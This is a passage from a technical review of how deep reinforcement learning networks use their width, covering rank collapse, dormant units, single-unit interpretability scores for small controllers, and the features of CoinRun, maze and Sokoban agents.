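Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effective rank of a value network's last hidden layer. They recorded the layer's activity on many inputs and computed the singular values of the resulting table, which measure how strongly the activity extends along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions whose singular values make up 99 per cent of the total. In networks trained on fixed datasets from Atari video games, the effective rank often fell to between 20 and 100 in a layer of 512 units. It also fell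 in SAC agents on continuous control tasks.

They traced the fall in rank to bootstrapping, in which a value network learns from targets that an earlier copy of itself helped compute. The rank fell even when they restarted the network from random weights before each round of fitting, but it didn't collapse when they trained the network on the returns the agent actually received. More updates per step of experience made the collapse worse, and performance generally declined along with the rank.

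PPO has this problem too. In *No Representation, No Trust* (2024), Moalla and colleagues connected the collapse of representations to failures in PPO and proposed a penalty on how far a policy's hidden activity moves during an update. When Shi, Han and colleagues tried this penalty on DoorKey with 16 dimensions and no exploration bonus, mean success rose from 0.3 to 11 per cent, but almost all of the gain came from one of the three runs.

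Rank figures from different papers are hard to compare because the definition of rank varies. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) squares the singular values before adding them up, which gives weak directions much less weight. Suppose a layer of 64 units has two singular values equal to 10 and the other 62 equal to 0.1. Its rank is 62 under the definition of Kumar and colleagues, but 2 if the singular values are squared first.

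A low rank can be appropriate for the task. A pendulum policy that stores only an angle and a velocity should have a rank of about two, and Kumar and colleagues note that falling rank usually helps generalization in supervised learning. Low rank is harmful when the task requires more directions than the network still uses. In a small grid world where they could compute the correct values, the hidden layer became steadily worse at representing those values as the rank collapsed. After such a collapse, even a layer of 512 units could have less usable capacity than its task requires.

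### Dormant units

Some of a network's width also goes unused when units stop responding. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) score each unit by dividing its average absolute activity by the average for its layer. They call a unit dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of zero, only units that never respond are dormant.

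The share of dormant units rose steadily while agents learned Atari games, and SAC agents on simulated robots showed the same trend. The main cause appears to be changing training targets. In an image classifier, the number of dormant units fell when the labels stayed fixed and jumped whenever the researchers shuffled them. Removing dormant units during training didn't hurt an agent's performance, so the current policy didn't need them. But the lost units did matter for later learning, since a network with many dormant units was worse than a fresh network at learning to imitate a better agent.

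A threshold above zero can classify a unit as dormant even though it carries a sparse feature, the kind that a crowded layer would put into superposition. Suppose a unit detects stumbles, which occur on 1 per cent of inputs, and has an activity of 5 during a stumble and 0 otherwise. Its average activity is 0.05, so if the layer's average is 1, its score is also 0.05. The unit would therefore count as dormant at the threshold of 0.1 that Sokar and colleagues used in most of their experiments with resets.

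Researchers now use dormancy and rank mostly to diagnose when a network loses plasticity, the ability to keep learning from new data, and they increasingly question both measures. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which dead units and feature rank were inconsistent or misleading indicators of plasticity. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that, in a newer architecture with layer normalization and skip connections, the dormancy score misses units that have stopped learning.

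The two measures can also give opposite results. In *PRIME* (2026), a study of drones that learn to provide emergency communications, networks trained with the standard algorithm had 40 to 45 per cent dormant units and an effective rank of 9 to 10. Networks trained with the proposed method had fewer dormant units, 10 to 18 per cent, but a lower rank, about 7. The study attributes the higher rank to noise from nearly inactive units. If so, rank can overstate usable width as well as understate it.

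In simulated robots, the amount of dormancy depends heavily on the training setup. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) trained walking robots on changing tasks for 400 million steps. With ordinary training, the dormant share rose throughout and accelerated after 200 to 300 million steps, about when returns declined. Methods that reset some units kept the share nearly flat. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) found almost no dormant units on HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, but its networks for that task used tanh. A tanh unit stuck near 1 has high activity, so it would not count as dormant even though it carries almost no information about the state. The same study found that on simple control tasks, networks trained by evolutionary methods had about as many dormant units as untrained networks on the same states, so training doesn't cause all dormancy.

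*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) reports much higher dormancy on HalfCheetah when SAC is trained with many updates per step of experience, a setting that tends to increase both dormancy and rank collapse. About three quarters of the units were dormant on HalfCheetah and about half on Ant, a four-legged robot. Yet on HalfCheetah, the effective rank of the value network fell by only 5 to 10 per cent from its peak after learning began, which again shows that dormancy and effective rank are only loosely connected.

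If three quarters of a 256-unit layer were dormant, 64 units would remain. HalfCheetah's standard observation has 17 numbers, so the layer would still have more than enough dimensions to give each number its own. But a policy that needed 100 sparse features of those numbers would have too few dimensions to give each feature its own, even though the full layer has more than twice as many units as features.

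## What single units encode in trained pendulum, walking and driving controllers

Rank and dormancy measure how much of a layer a network uses, but not what its units respond to. Under the third inference, a layer with spare capacity should give each feature its own unit, and testing this requires examining individual units. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) notes that relatively little interpretability work has been done on robotics, so the evidence comes from a few small studies.

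Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, scored single units in controllers for three tasks: the pendulum, the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, and a simulated car that follows its lane using camera images. They trained the pendulum and HalfCheetah controllers with PPO and the driving controllers by imitation. In each network they examined one small layer near the output, with 4 units for the pendulum, 10 for HalfCheetah and 8 for driving. The state descriptions they used have 2, 17 and 6 variables, respectively.

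### Deriving factors from the units

A researcher needs a list of features to decide whether a unit responds to only one, and nobody has such a list for a trained controller. Wang and colleagues derive one from the units. They run the trained policy and record the state and every unit's response at each step. For each unit, they fit a decision tree, a set of nested yes/no conditions on the state variables that predicts the unit's response. Each path through the tree has at most three conditions, and each end point must cover at least a tenth of the recorded steps.

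Such a route, or decision path, covers a region of the state space where the unit's response is roughly constant. In one pendulum network, a path consists of the conditions "angle at most −2.18 radians" and "angular velocity above 0.69". Wang and colleagues pool the paths from all the units in a layer and treat each path as a factor, a yes/no property of the state. Their scores measure how much information each unit carries about each factor.

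### How pendulum units divide the state plane

Wang and colleagues print the rules for all four units in one pendulum network of each of six types. The types are a fully connected network, four recurrent designs (GRU, LSTM, ODE-RNN and CfC), and the neural circuit policy (NCP), a sparsely wired recurrent network in which signals pass from sensory units through interneurons and command neurons to motor neurons. The table below counts the variables in the printed rules.

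| Network | Units that split on both variables | On angle only | On velocity only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully connected | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| GRU | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| ODE-RNN | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| CfC | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| NCP | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Of the 24 units, 17 have regions bounded by both angle and velocity, even though every layer has two units per state variable. In the fully connected network, the three mixed units respond to velocity only when the angle is below a negative threshold, so each distinguishes velocities on only one side of upright.

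The NCP comes closest to having one unit per variable. One of its units splits only on whether the velocity exceeds 0.33, and another splits only on the angle. A third has separate response levels for clockwise motion with the rod near upright, hanging to the left and hanging to the right. Wang and colleagues report that the NCP units roughly divide the state plane into quadrants and specialize in different parts of it. Mixed units are unsurprising in a swing-up, where the right torque depends on combinations of angle and velocity.

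None of the shallow trees fitted to the CfC network's units splits on velocity, but the policy probably uses velocity to control the rod. Information about velocity may lie in variations in the units' activity that are too small to produce a split, and the output can still pick them up by comparing units. A unit whose tree splits only on angle may therefore also encode velocity.

### The mutual-information gap and modularity

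Both scores use mutual information, written I, which is the amount by which knowing a unit's response reduces uncertainty about a factor. The initial uncertainty is the factor's entropy, H. The mutual-information gap for factor k is

gapₖ = [ I(z*; k) − maxⱼ I(zⱼ; k | kⱼ) ] / H(k).

Here z* is the response of the unit most informative about factor k, j runs over the other units, and kⱼ is the factor that unit j is most informative about. The bar means that the second term counts only the information unit j gives about k beyond what kⱼ already implies. This correction is necessary because the factors are correlated. For example, moving forward fast rules out moving forward slowly.

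Modularity compares factors within one unit. For unit i and a pool of K factors, it is

modularityᵢ = 1 − Σ I(zᵢ; k | kᵢ)² / [ (K − 1) I(zᵢ; kᵢ)² ],

where the sum runs over all the factors except the unit's favourite. A unit that reveals something about only one factor scores 1.

Wang and colleagues average the gap over factors and modularity over units. For fully connected networks, modularity is 0.94 on the pendulum, 0.96 on HalfCheetah and 0.97 on driving, while the gap varies more across these tasks.

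| Network | Gap, pendulum | Gap, HalfCheetah | Gap, driving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully connected | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| GRU | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| LSTM | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| CfC | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| NCP | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

NCPs have the largest gap on all three tasks. Their sparse wiring is a plausible reason. A fully connected layer can rotate its features freely among its units, but many rotations would need connections that an NCP doesn't have. But an NCP's units also follow differential equations with adjustable time constants, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wiring.

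Wang and colleagues consider the gap the more useful score because networks with larger gaps tended to have fewer and shorter rules (rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.77). But we should expect some agreement, since the gap and the rules come from the same trees. In a separate test, ten people saw a camera image and the rules for a driving policy, then guessed which of two steering angles the policy would choose. They were right 65 per cent of the time with rules from NCPs and 60 per cent with rules from other networks, a difference no larger than the spread in either result.

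### High and low scores without polysemantic units

Neither score measures whether a unit mixes state variables. For example, a unit might have four response levels, one for each of four equally common ranges of the pendulum's angle. Each range becomes a factor, and if no other unit carries information about these ranges, all four gaps are 1. The gaps would still be 1 if the four levels instead matched the four combinations of side and direction of motion, again equally common, even though the unit would then mix angle with velocity. Modularity is also the same in both cases. It is 0.28 if these four factors are the only ones, and 0.89 if the pool contains 16 more about which the unit carries no information.

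This happens because the factors are the units' own regions. A region bounded by angle and velocity counts as one factor, just as a range of angles does. A layer can therefore score well even if every unit mixes the state variables, as long as each unit has its own regions.

A low gap can come from duplication. Adding an exact copy of the angle unit to the layer lowers the average gap from 1 to 0.36, even though neither unit mixes variables, because the copy carries nearly as much information as the original about three of the four ranges. In the CfC pendulum network, two units have almost the same rules, with boundaries at −0.03 and −0.05 radians, and Wang and colleagues observe that CfC paths overlap heavily. CfC networks and ODE-RNNs have similar average gaps (0.29 and 0.31), although the printed CfC units split on angle alone and the printed ODE-RNN units all split on both variables.

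The gap is also low when no unit identifies a factor well, since it can't exceed the share of the factor's entropy that the best unit accounts for. Polysemantic units could contribute to this, because if a unit responds equally strongly in two unrelated regions, its response alone can't distinguish them. A gap of 0.30 could come from polysemantic units, duplication or both.

The modularity scores look high partly because the formula divides by the number of factors. The fully connected pendulum networks have about five paths per unit, so there are about 20 factors. A unit would then score about 0.94 if it carried equal information about two factors and none about the rest. On HalfCheetah, which has about 57 factors, a unit would score about 0.96 if it carried information about only three factors, equally. Modularity of 0.94 to 0.97 is therefore compatible with units that each encode two or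 three factors.

Rare features barely affect either score. Each path must cover at least 10 per cent of the recorded steps, so a stumble that occurs on 1 per cent of them can't become a separate factor. A layer could represent many such features in superposition without changing the list of factors.

### Why the fall from 0.30 to 0.14 is not a clean test

For fully connected networks, the gap falls from the pendulum to HalfCheetah to driving, which might suggest that harder tasks have more entangled units. But the number of state variables doesn't explain this order, since driving has 6 and a lower gap than HalfCheetah, which has 17. For NCPs, the gap is slightly higher on driving than on the pendulum.

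The driving networks also learn by imitation and receive images through convolutional layers, while the others learn from rewards and receive state measurements. Layer size affects the gap too, because the gap subtracts the score of the best competing unit. The pendulum layer has three competing units for each factor and the HalfCheetah layer has nine, so the best competing unit will tend to score higher in HalfCheetah even if each unit is just as selective.

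The tree settings also affect the result. When Wang and colleagues raised the minimum size of an end point from 10 to 20 per cent of the data, the gap for fully connected pendulum networks rose from 0.30 to 0.38. The gap for NCPs fell from 0.37 to 0.34, which reversed the order of the two types. The 0.08 rise in the fully connected score is half the difference between the pendulum and driving scores.

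### Units in a runner and a car

Individual units are easier to interpret than the averages. In an NCP trained on HalfCheetah, one command neuron's activity rises and falls with the gait. The decision tree for that neuron uses the angle of the back thigh and the velocity of the front shin to separate the phase when a foot is on the ground from the phase in the air.

Another command neuron responds most strongly when the runner is about to trip. One branch of its tree corresponds to a foot landing too early, and another to the body flipping forward. After steps in the early-landing branch, the reward for forward progress on the next step averages 5.4, compared with 6.2 after other steps. After steps in the flipping branch, the reward is at first higher than after other steps (7.1 against 5.4), but four steps later it is lower (5.0 against 6.7).

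It is hard to say whether this unit is polysemantic. Early landing and flipping could be two features, or two degrees of one feature such as "the gait is failing". The unit responds at different levels to the two branches, so later units could respond to them differently, but it would take an intervention to show whether they do. Each branch covers at least a tenth of the steps, so neither is sparse.

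Wang and colleagues removed the eight command neurons of an NCP that drives the car, one at a time, and measured how much of the route the car completed before crashing. Removing any of five neurons cut this to between 3 and 29 per cent. Removing any of the other three left it at 97 per cent or more. Two of those three mostly follow the car's speed and are among the easiest units to describe, but the car can keep to its lane with either one removed. The third has no clear relation to any state variable.

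### Logical formulas for the units of a lunar lander

Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a wider layer. They trained DQN agents on LunarLander, in which a small craft must land on a pad. The state has eight variables: two for position, two for velocity, the tilt, its rate of change, and a contact sensor for each leg. The network estimates the value of each action and has three hidden layers of 64 units. They examined the last of these layers, which has eight units per state variable.

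Their method starts from a vocabulary of basic concepts. They divide each continuous variable into four ranges, with boundaries where the agent's own estimates of future reward change most. With the two leg contacts, this gives 26 basic concepts. For each unit, a search then combines them with "and", "or" and "not" into a short formula that is true, as nearly as possible, exactly when the unit is active. The score is the Jaccard similarity:

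J = (states where the unit is active and the formula is true) / (states where at least one of these holds).

One unit matches "left leg and right leg touching the ground" with a score of 0.984, so it is close to a pure landing detector. Another matches a region to the lower left of the pad, or contact by the left leg below a certain height, with a score of 0.840. Unit 41 matches a five-concept formula with a score of 0.999. It is active at high altitude, at high sideways speed, or when the right leg is off the ground and the craft is moving or rotating in certain ways.

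Jiang and colleagues interpret unit 41 as tracking a high-energy state, so a unit that seems polysemantic when each variable is considered separately may have a single meaning. The score is weak evidence for this, because a formula that is true in every state gets a score equal to the fraction of states in which the unit is active. If unit 41 is active in 95 per cent of states, such a formula would score 0.95.

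Jiang and colleagues checked that the formulas reflect how the agent decides by changing the state and watching the response. Unit 5 is active when the craft is to the right of the pad. Moving the craft from 0.27 right of the pad to 0.24 left of it changed the unit's input from 4.00 to −4.48, and the agent switched from the left engine to the main engine. This fits the formula but doesn't show that unit 5 caused the switch, because the move also affected every other unit that depends on position. Setting unit 5's activity directly would be a better test.

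They also explained units in an agent that plays blackjack, where the state is the player's total, the dealer's visible card and whether the player holds a usable ace. One unit is active for totals from 17 to 21, with a score of 0.92, and another for totals from 6 to 10, with a score of 0.79. Different units therefore respond to different ranges of a single state variable, much like the bumps that could represent a pendulum's angle. This means there can be more features than variables even when the units have simple descriptions.

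Jiang and colleagues don't report what share of the 64 units have a simple description. They describe four lunar-lander units in detail, but the ones that closely match a simple description may not be typical. They also left out units that were active in fewer than 5 per cent of states, which excludes any unit that responds only to a rare event.

Jiang and colleagues' comparison of network sizes bears more directly on the third inference. As they widened the layers, the average match between units and formulas fell steadily, although every network solved the task. They attribute this to knowledge spreading over more units, and chose 64 units per layer partly to keep the units readable. If spare width gave each variable its own unit, the match should have improved or at least stayed level. The decline may partly reflect the limited vocabulary, since units in a wider layer could track precise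 quantities that no short formula expresses. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that width alone makes units readable.

### Controllers wired like a worm's reflex

In *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (March 2018), Lechner, Hasani and Grosu described a smaller forerunner of the NCPs that Wang and colleagues tested. They took the circuit that makes the worm *C. elegans* move away from a touch and trained it to control simulated machines and park a real rover. They left the wiring unchanged and used random search to adjust the properties of the neurons and connections, keeping changes that improved the reward.

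The circuit has four sensory neurons. A variable that can be positive or negative needs two of them, one for each sign, so on most tasks the controller received only two variables. For a pendulum on a moving cart, these were the pendulum's angle and the cart's position. After training, one chain of neurons kept the pendulum from falling to the left and another kept it from falling to the right. This division is easy to interpret, but the researchers had partly built it in, because negative and positive angles entered through different neurons at the start of the two chains.

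*Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2018) added HalfCheetah to the tasks and measured how each neuron contributed to parking the rover. The circuit has 11 neurons and 28 connections. As the rover parked, one command neuron was highly active in right turns and another in left turns. Again, the design had already linked these neurons to the corresponding motors. Some neurons had no fixed role, even in this small circuit. The activity of two of them rose and fell with that of the right-turn motor neuron during some phases of parking and moved in the opposite direction during others.

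Hasani and colleagues fitted HalfCheetah to the circuit by adding a linear layer that compressed its 17 observations into two numbers. The average return was still about 2,590, compared with about 1,270 for an ordinary fully connected network with as many units. Wang and colleagues' fully connected networks, which were trained with PPO and had much wider early layers, averaged about 5,190. The training methods differ too much for a close comparison, but two weighted sums of the observations, together with the circuit's memory, were evidently enough for a moderately successful gait. This supports the first inference for that level of performance, since the policy needed far fewer inputs than the body has state variables.

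### Few units or spare units

Wang and colleagues call compact networks easier to interpret by nature because they have fewer neurons, but warn that behaviour can still be spread across several of them. The low-dimensional argument instead depends on a network having more dimensions than features. Making a layer smaller leaves fewer units to inspect but makes it more likely that features must share them.

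In the HalfCheetah networks, the measured layer has 10 units for 17 state variables. If it represented all 17 as separate features, the bound from the toy models would require a total squared overlap of at least 11.9. Since most of these variables are dense, the layer would more likely discard some of them. It may not need them all, because it sits just before the output and only has to determine six torques. The low-dimensional argument applies much better to an earlier layer, which has 256 units and receives the 17 observations directly, but the scores don't cover that layer.

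Wang and colleagues also applied their method to one wide layer, with 128 units, in a Decision Transformer, a sequence model already trained to control HalfCheetah. The gap was 0.17, with a spread of 0.09, and modularity was 0.98. Both values are close to those of the compact networks, although this layer has more than seven units per state variable. The network's design and training also differ, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of width alone. Ten perpendicular directions accounted for 82 per cent of the variance in the layer's activity.

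A wide layer is also harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that 128 units produced too many rules for a person to follow, and they proposed deriving the rules from the ten directions with the largest variance instead of from individual units. This suits a layer whose features are separate but spread over many units, although it can miss a feature that is rarely active.

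## What agents that see images represent beyond the task state

Most of the controllers in the previous section received short lists of measurements. When a controller receives images instead, its input has far more dimensions than its task. A 64-by-64-pixel picture of a pendulum, with three colour values per pixel, contains 12,288 numbers, although only the rod's angle changes from one picture to the next. A single picture also leaves out the angular velocity, so the network has to estimate it from several frames.

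A large input doesn't have to mean many features. Suppose a camera sees a row of 64 pixels, all black except for one white pixel at the object's position. If pixel k has the brightness pₖ, which is 0 or 1, the position is

x = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + … + 64·p₆₄,

and one linear unit can compute it. Small changes in appearance break this rule. For a black object on a white row, the same sum gives 2,080 − x. With two white objects it gives the sum of their positions and doesn't show which object is which. To find a position in a varied scene, the network first has to recognize the object, and that takes features for edges, colours, textures and parts of objects. The variety of appearances therefore matters more than the number of pixels. A background that never changes needs no features at all.

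Networks that process images often use the same units to represent several such features. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, note that many neurons represent several unrelated features.

### Counting dimensions from pixels to action

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent dodges buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin at the end of the level. In 2020, a team of interpretability researchers trained a network on it with PPO and examined what the network had learned. The network has five convolutional layers. Each applies the same small filters at every position in the image, and the outputs of one filter form a channel. The table is based on the assumption that the filters preserve the size of the image, so only the pooling steps between layers shrink it.

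| Stage | Positions | Channels | Total numbers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Image | 64 × 64 | 3 | 12,288 |
| Layer 1 | 64 × 64 | 16 | 65,536 |
| Layers 2 and 3 | 32 × 32 | 32 | 32,768 |
| Layer 4 | 16 × 16 | 32 | 8,192 |
| Layer 5 | 8 × 8 | 32 | 2,048 |
| Fully connected layers | – | – | 256, then 512 |
| Value and action outputs | – | – | 10 |

A layer with 32,768 activations has only 32 dimensions at each position, and these have to represent whatever might appear there, such as a wall, a piece of a platform, a box or an enemy. The first layer has only 16 dimensions to represent each patch of 7 by 7 pixels, or 147 numbers. Convolutional layers can therefore run short of dimensions even if the game has few variables. Most objects are also absent from most positions, so their features are sparse, and sparsity makes superposition more likely in the toy models.

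The number of features should rise over the early layers, as the network combines edges into objects. It could fall in later layers, because the network outputs only one value estimate and the probabilities of nine actions, three of which do nothing. But information about the scenery can persist, like the traces of the cart's spinning fan in the earlier example.

### Finding objects in the CoinRun network

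The researchers looked for features in the third layer, using attribution, which divides the network's output among the units of a hidden layer. Let a be the layer's activity and F(a) the value estimate that the rest of the network computes from it. The attribution of unit i is

aᵢ × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂aᵢ)(αa) dα,

which averages the output's sensitivity to the unit as the whole layer's activity grows from zero to its actual level. The attributions add up to F(a) − F(0). For example, if F = a₁a₂ and the activity is (2, 3), each unit gets 3, and the total is the correct 6. Multiplying each unit's activity by the sensitivity at the final point would give 6 to each unit and count the output twice.

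They then collected attributions from several thousand observations and applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates data as a weighted sum of a few directions, with no negative weights or entries. These directions corresponded to coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. Most were close to single channels. This supports the third inference for the main objects, although ruling out negative entries may itself favour directions close to single channels.

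Some directions still had mixed meanings. The researchers applied the same factorization to the layer's activity and labelled 16 directions by hand, and four of the labels name alternatives, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". The direction that detects coins is a clearer example. The network had no memory, so the game showed the agent's velocity as two shaded squares in the top left corner of the image, and the coin direction also responds to one of these squares when the agent moves right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the image, so later layers can separate the two meanings by position. The direction is therefore polysemantic if position is ignored, but its two features don't interfere.

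To test the features, the researchers changed the next layer's weights so that the buzzsaw direction no longer affected it. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent of levels, while other failures hardly changed. Removing the direction for enemies moving left raised failures caused by those enemies from 0.16 to 4.69 per cent, so the network evidently used both directions. When the researchers left the network unedited but made the buzzsaws invisible, buzzsaws caused failures on 32.2 per cent of levels, far more than with the edited network. The edited network must therefore have had other ways to detect buzzsaws.

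### More varied training, more readable features

The CoinRun researchers also varied the number of training levels, training two networks for each number. Two people independently judged how often eight features from each network made sense. The table shows averages over both networks, and the last column also averages over both judges.

| Training levels | New levels completed (%) | Features judged interpretable (%) |
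|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 63 | 20 |
| 300 | 67 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 74 | 14 |
| 3,000 | 90 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 97 | 68 |
| 30,000 | 99 | 85 |
| 100,000 | 99 | 84 |

Every network completed more than 99 per cent of its training levels. The network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorized how long each one took, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

The researchers proposed the diversity hypothesis based on these results, which is that a network usually develops readable features of a given kind, such as features for objects, if and only if its training data vary enough in that respect. CoinRun randomizes the layout of objects, and the readable features were about objects. The game has only a few visual patterns and simple rules, and the lower-level and higher-level features were hard to read.

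This is evidence against the idea that simpler environments produce more readable networks. The game's rules and the network's width stayed the same, so neither can explain why readability rose from about 20 to over 80 per cent. A network that memorizes levels might even need more features, each tied to one place in one level and therefore very sparse, but the experiment didn't count them.

The evidence is suggestive at best. The judges disagreed widely, rating 52.5 and 8.75 per cent of features interpretable for the same network trained on 100 levels. They could also sometimes guess the number of levels from the graphs they saw, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. The researchers called the hypothesis highly unproven. Their results from feature visualization, which searches for an image that strongly activates a unit, also complicate it, because the method produced only clouds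 of colour beyond the first layer. Retraining on randomly generated sprites, which should have made the images more varied, didn't help.

Under the hypothesis, a network that controls a pendulum from camera images could have a readable feature for the angle but unreadable visual features for locating the rod. This is because random starting positions vary the angle and the velocity, but every image shows the same rod on the same background.

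Later work on similar games hasn't settled the question. Networks trained to predict CoinRun's reward had a low test error but did not adequately represent the relevant features, and they badly mispredicted the reward in unfamiliar situations. The maze and clustering studies below used agents trained on many levels, so they can show what readable features look like in such agents but not whether the variety of levels produced them.

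### Eleven channels for one piece of cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that moves a mouse through a maze towards cheese. Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent on 100,000 mazes with the cheese always in the top right 5-by-5 corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right. The network takes a 64-by-64 image of the whole maze as input and has 15 convolutional layers.

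About halfway through the network, the activity consists of 128 channels of 16 by 16 positions. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 that are active where the cheese is. The cheese's position is only two numbers, so one channel would have been enough to mark it. Here, the network seems to use its spare width to represent the same position several times.

To check what the 11 channels contribute, the researchers replaced their activity with activity from a different maze. They measured the effect at decision squares, where the paths to the cheese and to the top right corner separate. The most likely action changed in 11 per cent of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in the same place, and in 40 per cent when the cheese was in a different place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly through the position of the cheese.

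The cheese channels may also carry information other than the cheese's position. Averaged over all squares in 30 mazes, replacing their activity with activity from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed the action probabilities by 0.88 per cent, compared with 1.26 per cent when the cheese's place was random. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.60 and 0.54 per cent. If the cheese channels carried only the cheese's position, the 0.88 per cent should have been close to zero. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have selected channels with unusually large effects. That would explain why 0.88 is higher than 0.60, but not why the channels have any effect when the cheese hasn't moved.

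Setting a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5 often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average per-step probability of taking the direct path to the target was 0.647 after editing channel 55 and 0.695 after editing all 11 channels. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The channels also aren't exact copies of each other, because editing channel 42 affects behaviour only in some parts of the maze.

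Edits to the whole layer give some evidence about overlap. The researchers computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the layer's activity without the cheese from its activity with the cheese. When they subtracted this vector as the mouse moved through the maze, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. At the decision squares of 100 mazes, the median probability of heading for the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. They made a second vector that draws the mouse to the top right corner. Applying both edits at once produced both effects without destructive interference, which surprised the researchers. We would expect this if the two directions overlapped little, but the test measured behaviour, not the angle between the vectors.

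### Channels for directions and plans

The same network represents actions in layers nearer the output. The post *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* compared mazes that differ in a single wall, which determines whether the path to the cheese leads up or right. In the last convolutional layer, channel 121 is highly active when the mouse should go up, and channel 73 when it should go right. Of the ten channels with the largest effects, seven mainly represented one direction and three mainly represented two ("down or left", "up or left" and "up or right").

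Some of this mixing may disappear if the channels are described better. The mouse starts in the bottom left corner, and its training goal was always near the top right. "Up or right" could therefore mean "onwards" and "down or left" could mean "back", but "up or left" doesn't fit this explanation. The post reports checks on random mazes only for channels 121 and 73, so the other labels are tentative.

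Even the clear channels retain an ambiguity from training. When channel 73 was highly active at a decision square and the cheese was in its usual corner, the path to the cheese almost always led right. When the channel was highly active but the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went right in 98 per cent of cases, although the cheese lay that way in only 33 per cent. During training, "towards the cheese" and "towards the top right" nearly always agreed, so training put little pressure on the network to separate them. The diversity hypothesis would predict this kind of blend.

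The post also set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where going up seldom helps. The mouse then found the cheese in 52 per cent of mazes, up from 40 per cent. Setting 16 important channels to zero in one of the original test mazes changed the policy considerably, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. Information about direction is therefore spread over many channels, although there are only four directions.

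An agent may also need features for things that haven't happened yet. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* examines a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto goals. High activity at a position in one of the network's "path channels" means that the agent will push a box at that position in the channel's direction. The network extends these plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, and negative activity at obstacles removes dead-end steps. On a 10-by-10 board, four directions give 400 possible such values, even if the puzzle contains only a few boxes. The plan follows from the state but isn't part of it, so the first inference fails even in a task where every variable is visible.

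### Clusters with two meanings

Features can also represent whole situations. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, trained PPO agents on four games from Procgen, the collection that includes CoinRun. They added a module that compresses the agent's features to two dimensions and assigns each state to one of eight clusters. In the game Ninja, one cluster contains states where the agent walks along a ledge before a high jump, and another contains states where it approaches the right edge. Fifteen people watched clips from the clusters of three games and rated how much they agreed that each cluster showed a consistent skill, and their average rating was above 4 out of 5.

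One Ninja cluster has two interpretations, as a polysemantic unit would, but for a different reason. Zhang and colleagues chose eight clusters so that most would have one meaning, and using more clusters might have split this one. Each state also belongs to only one cluster, whereas a layer can represent several features at once.

The module trains together with the agent, pulls features in the same cluster closer together and passes the cluster's identity to the policy, so the clusters don't show that ordinary agents organize their features this way. The features of an agent without the module formed no clear clusters in a standard two-dimensional plot. The clusters still help to show which cues the agent uses. In Ninja, the agent should move right to touch a mushroom, but the cluster for this behaviour depended on the wall at the right edge. A label such as "approaching the mushroom" would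 therefore have described the task rather than the feature. In one episode where the wall was visible and the mushroom wasn't, the agent went back and forth on a ledge for a long time.

### What a reconstruction loss keeps

The agents discussed so far learned from reward, but many newer agents also train a world model. The model compresses what the agent has seen into a latent state and uses that state to predict the future. Its training objectives affect which features the latent state keeps.

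DreamerV3, a widely used example, has a latent state that combines a recurrent memory with a set of discrete random variables. According to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), decoder networks use this state to reconstruct the observation and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. The policy then trains on imagined sequences of latent states instead of images.

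Training a model to reconstruct images favors whatever takes up the most pixels. Suppose an agent has to catch a ball that covers 4 pixels while clouds covering 400 pixels drift past. If each misplaced pixel adds the same error, losing track of the clouds adds 100 times as much error as losing track of the ball. A latent state with too few dimensions for both would encode the clouds. Training a policy only on reward doesn't favor encoding the clouds, because they don't affect the reward, though traces of them may remain.

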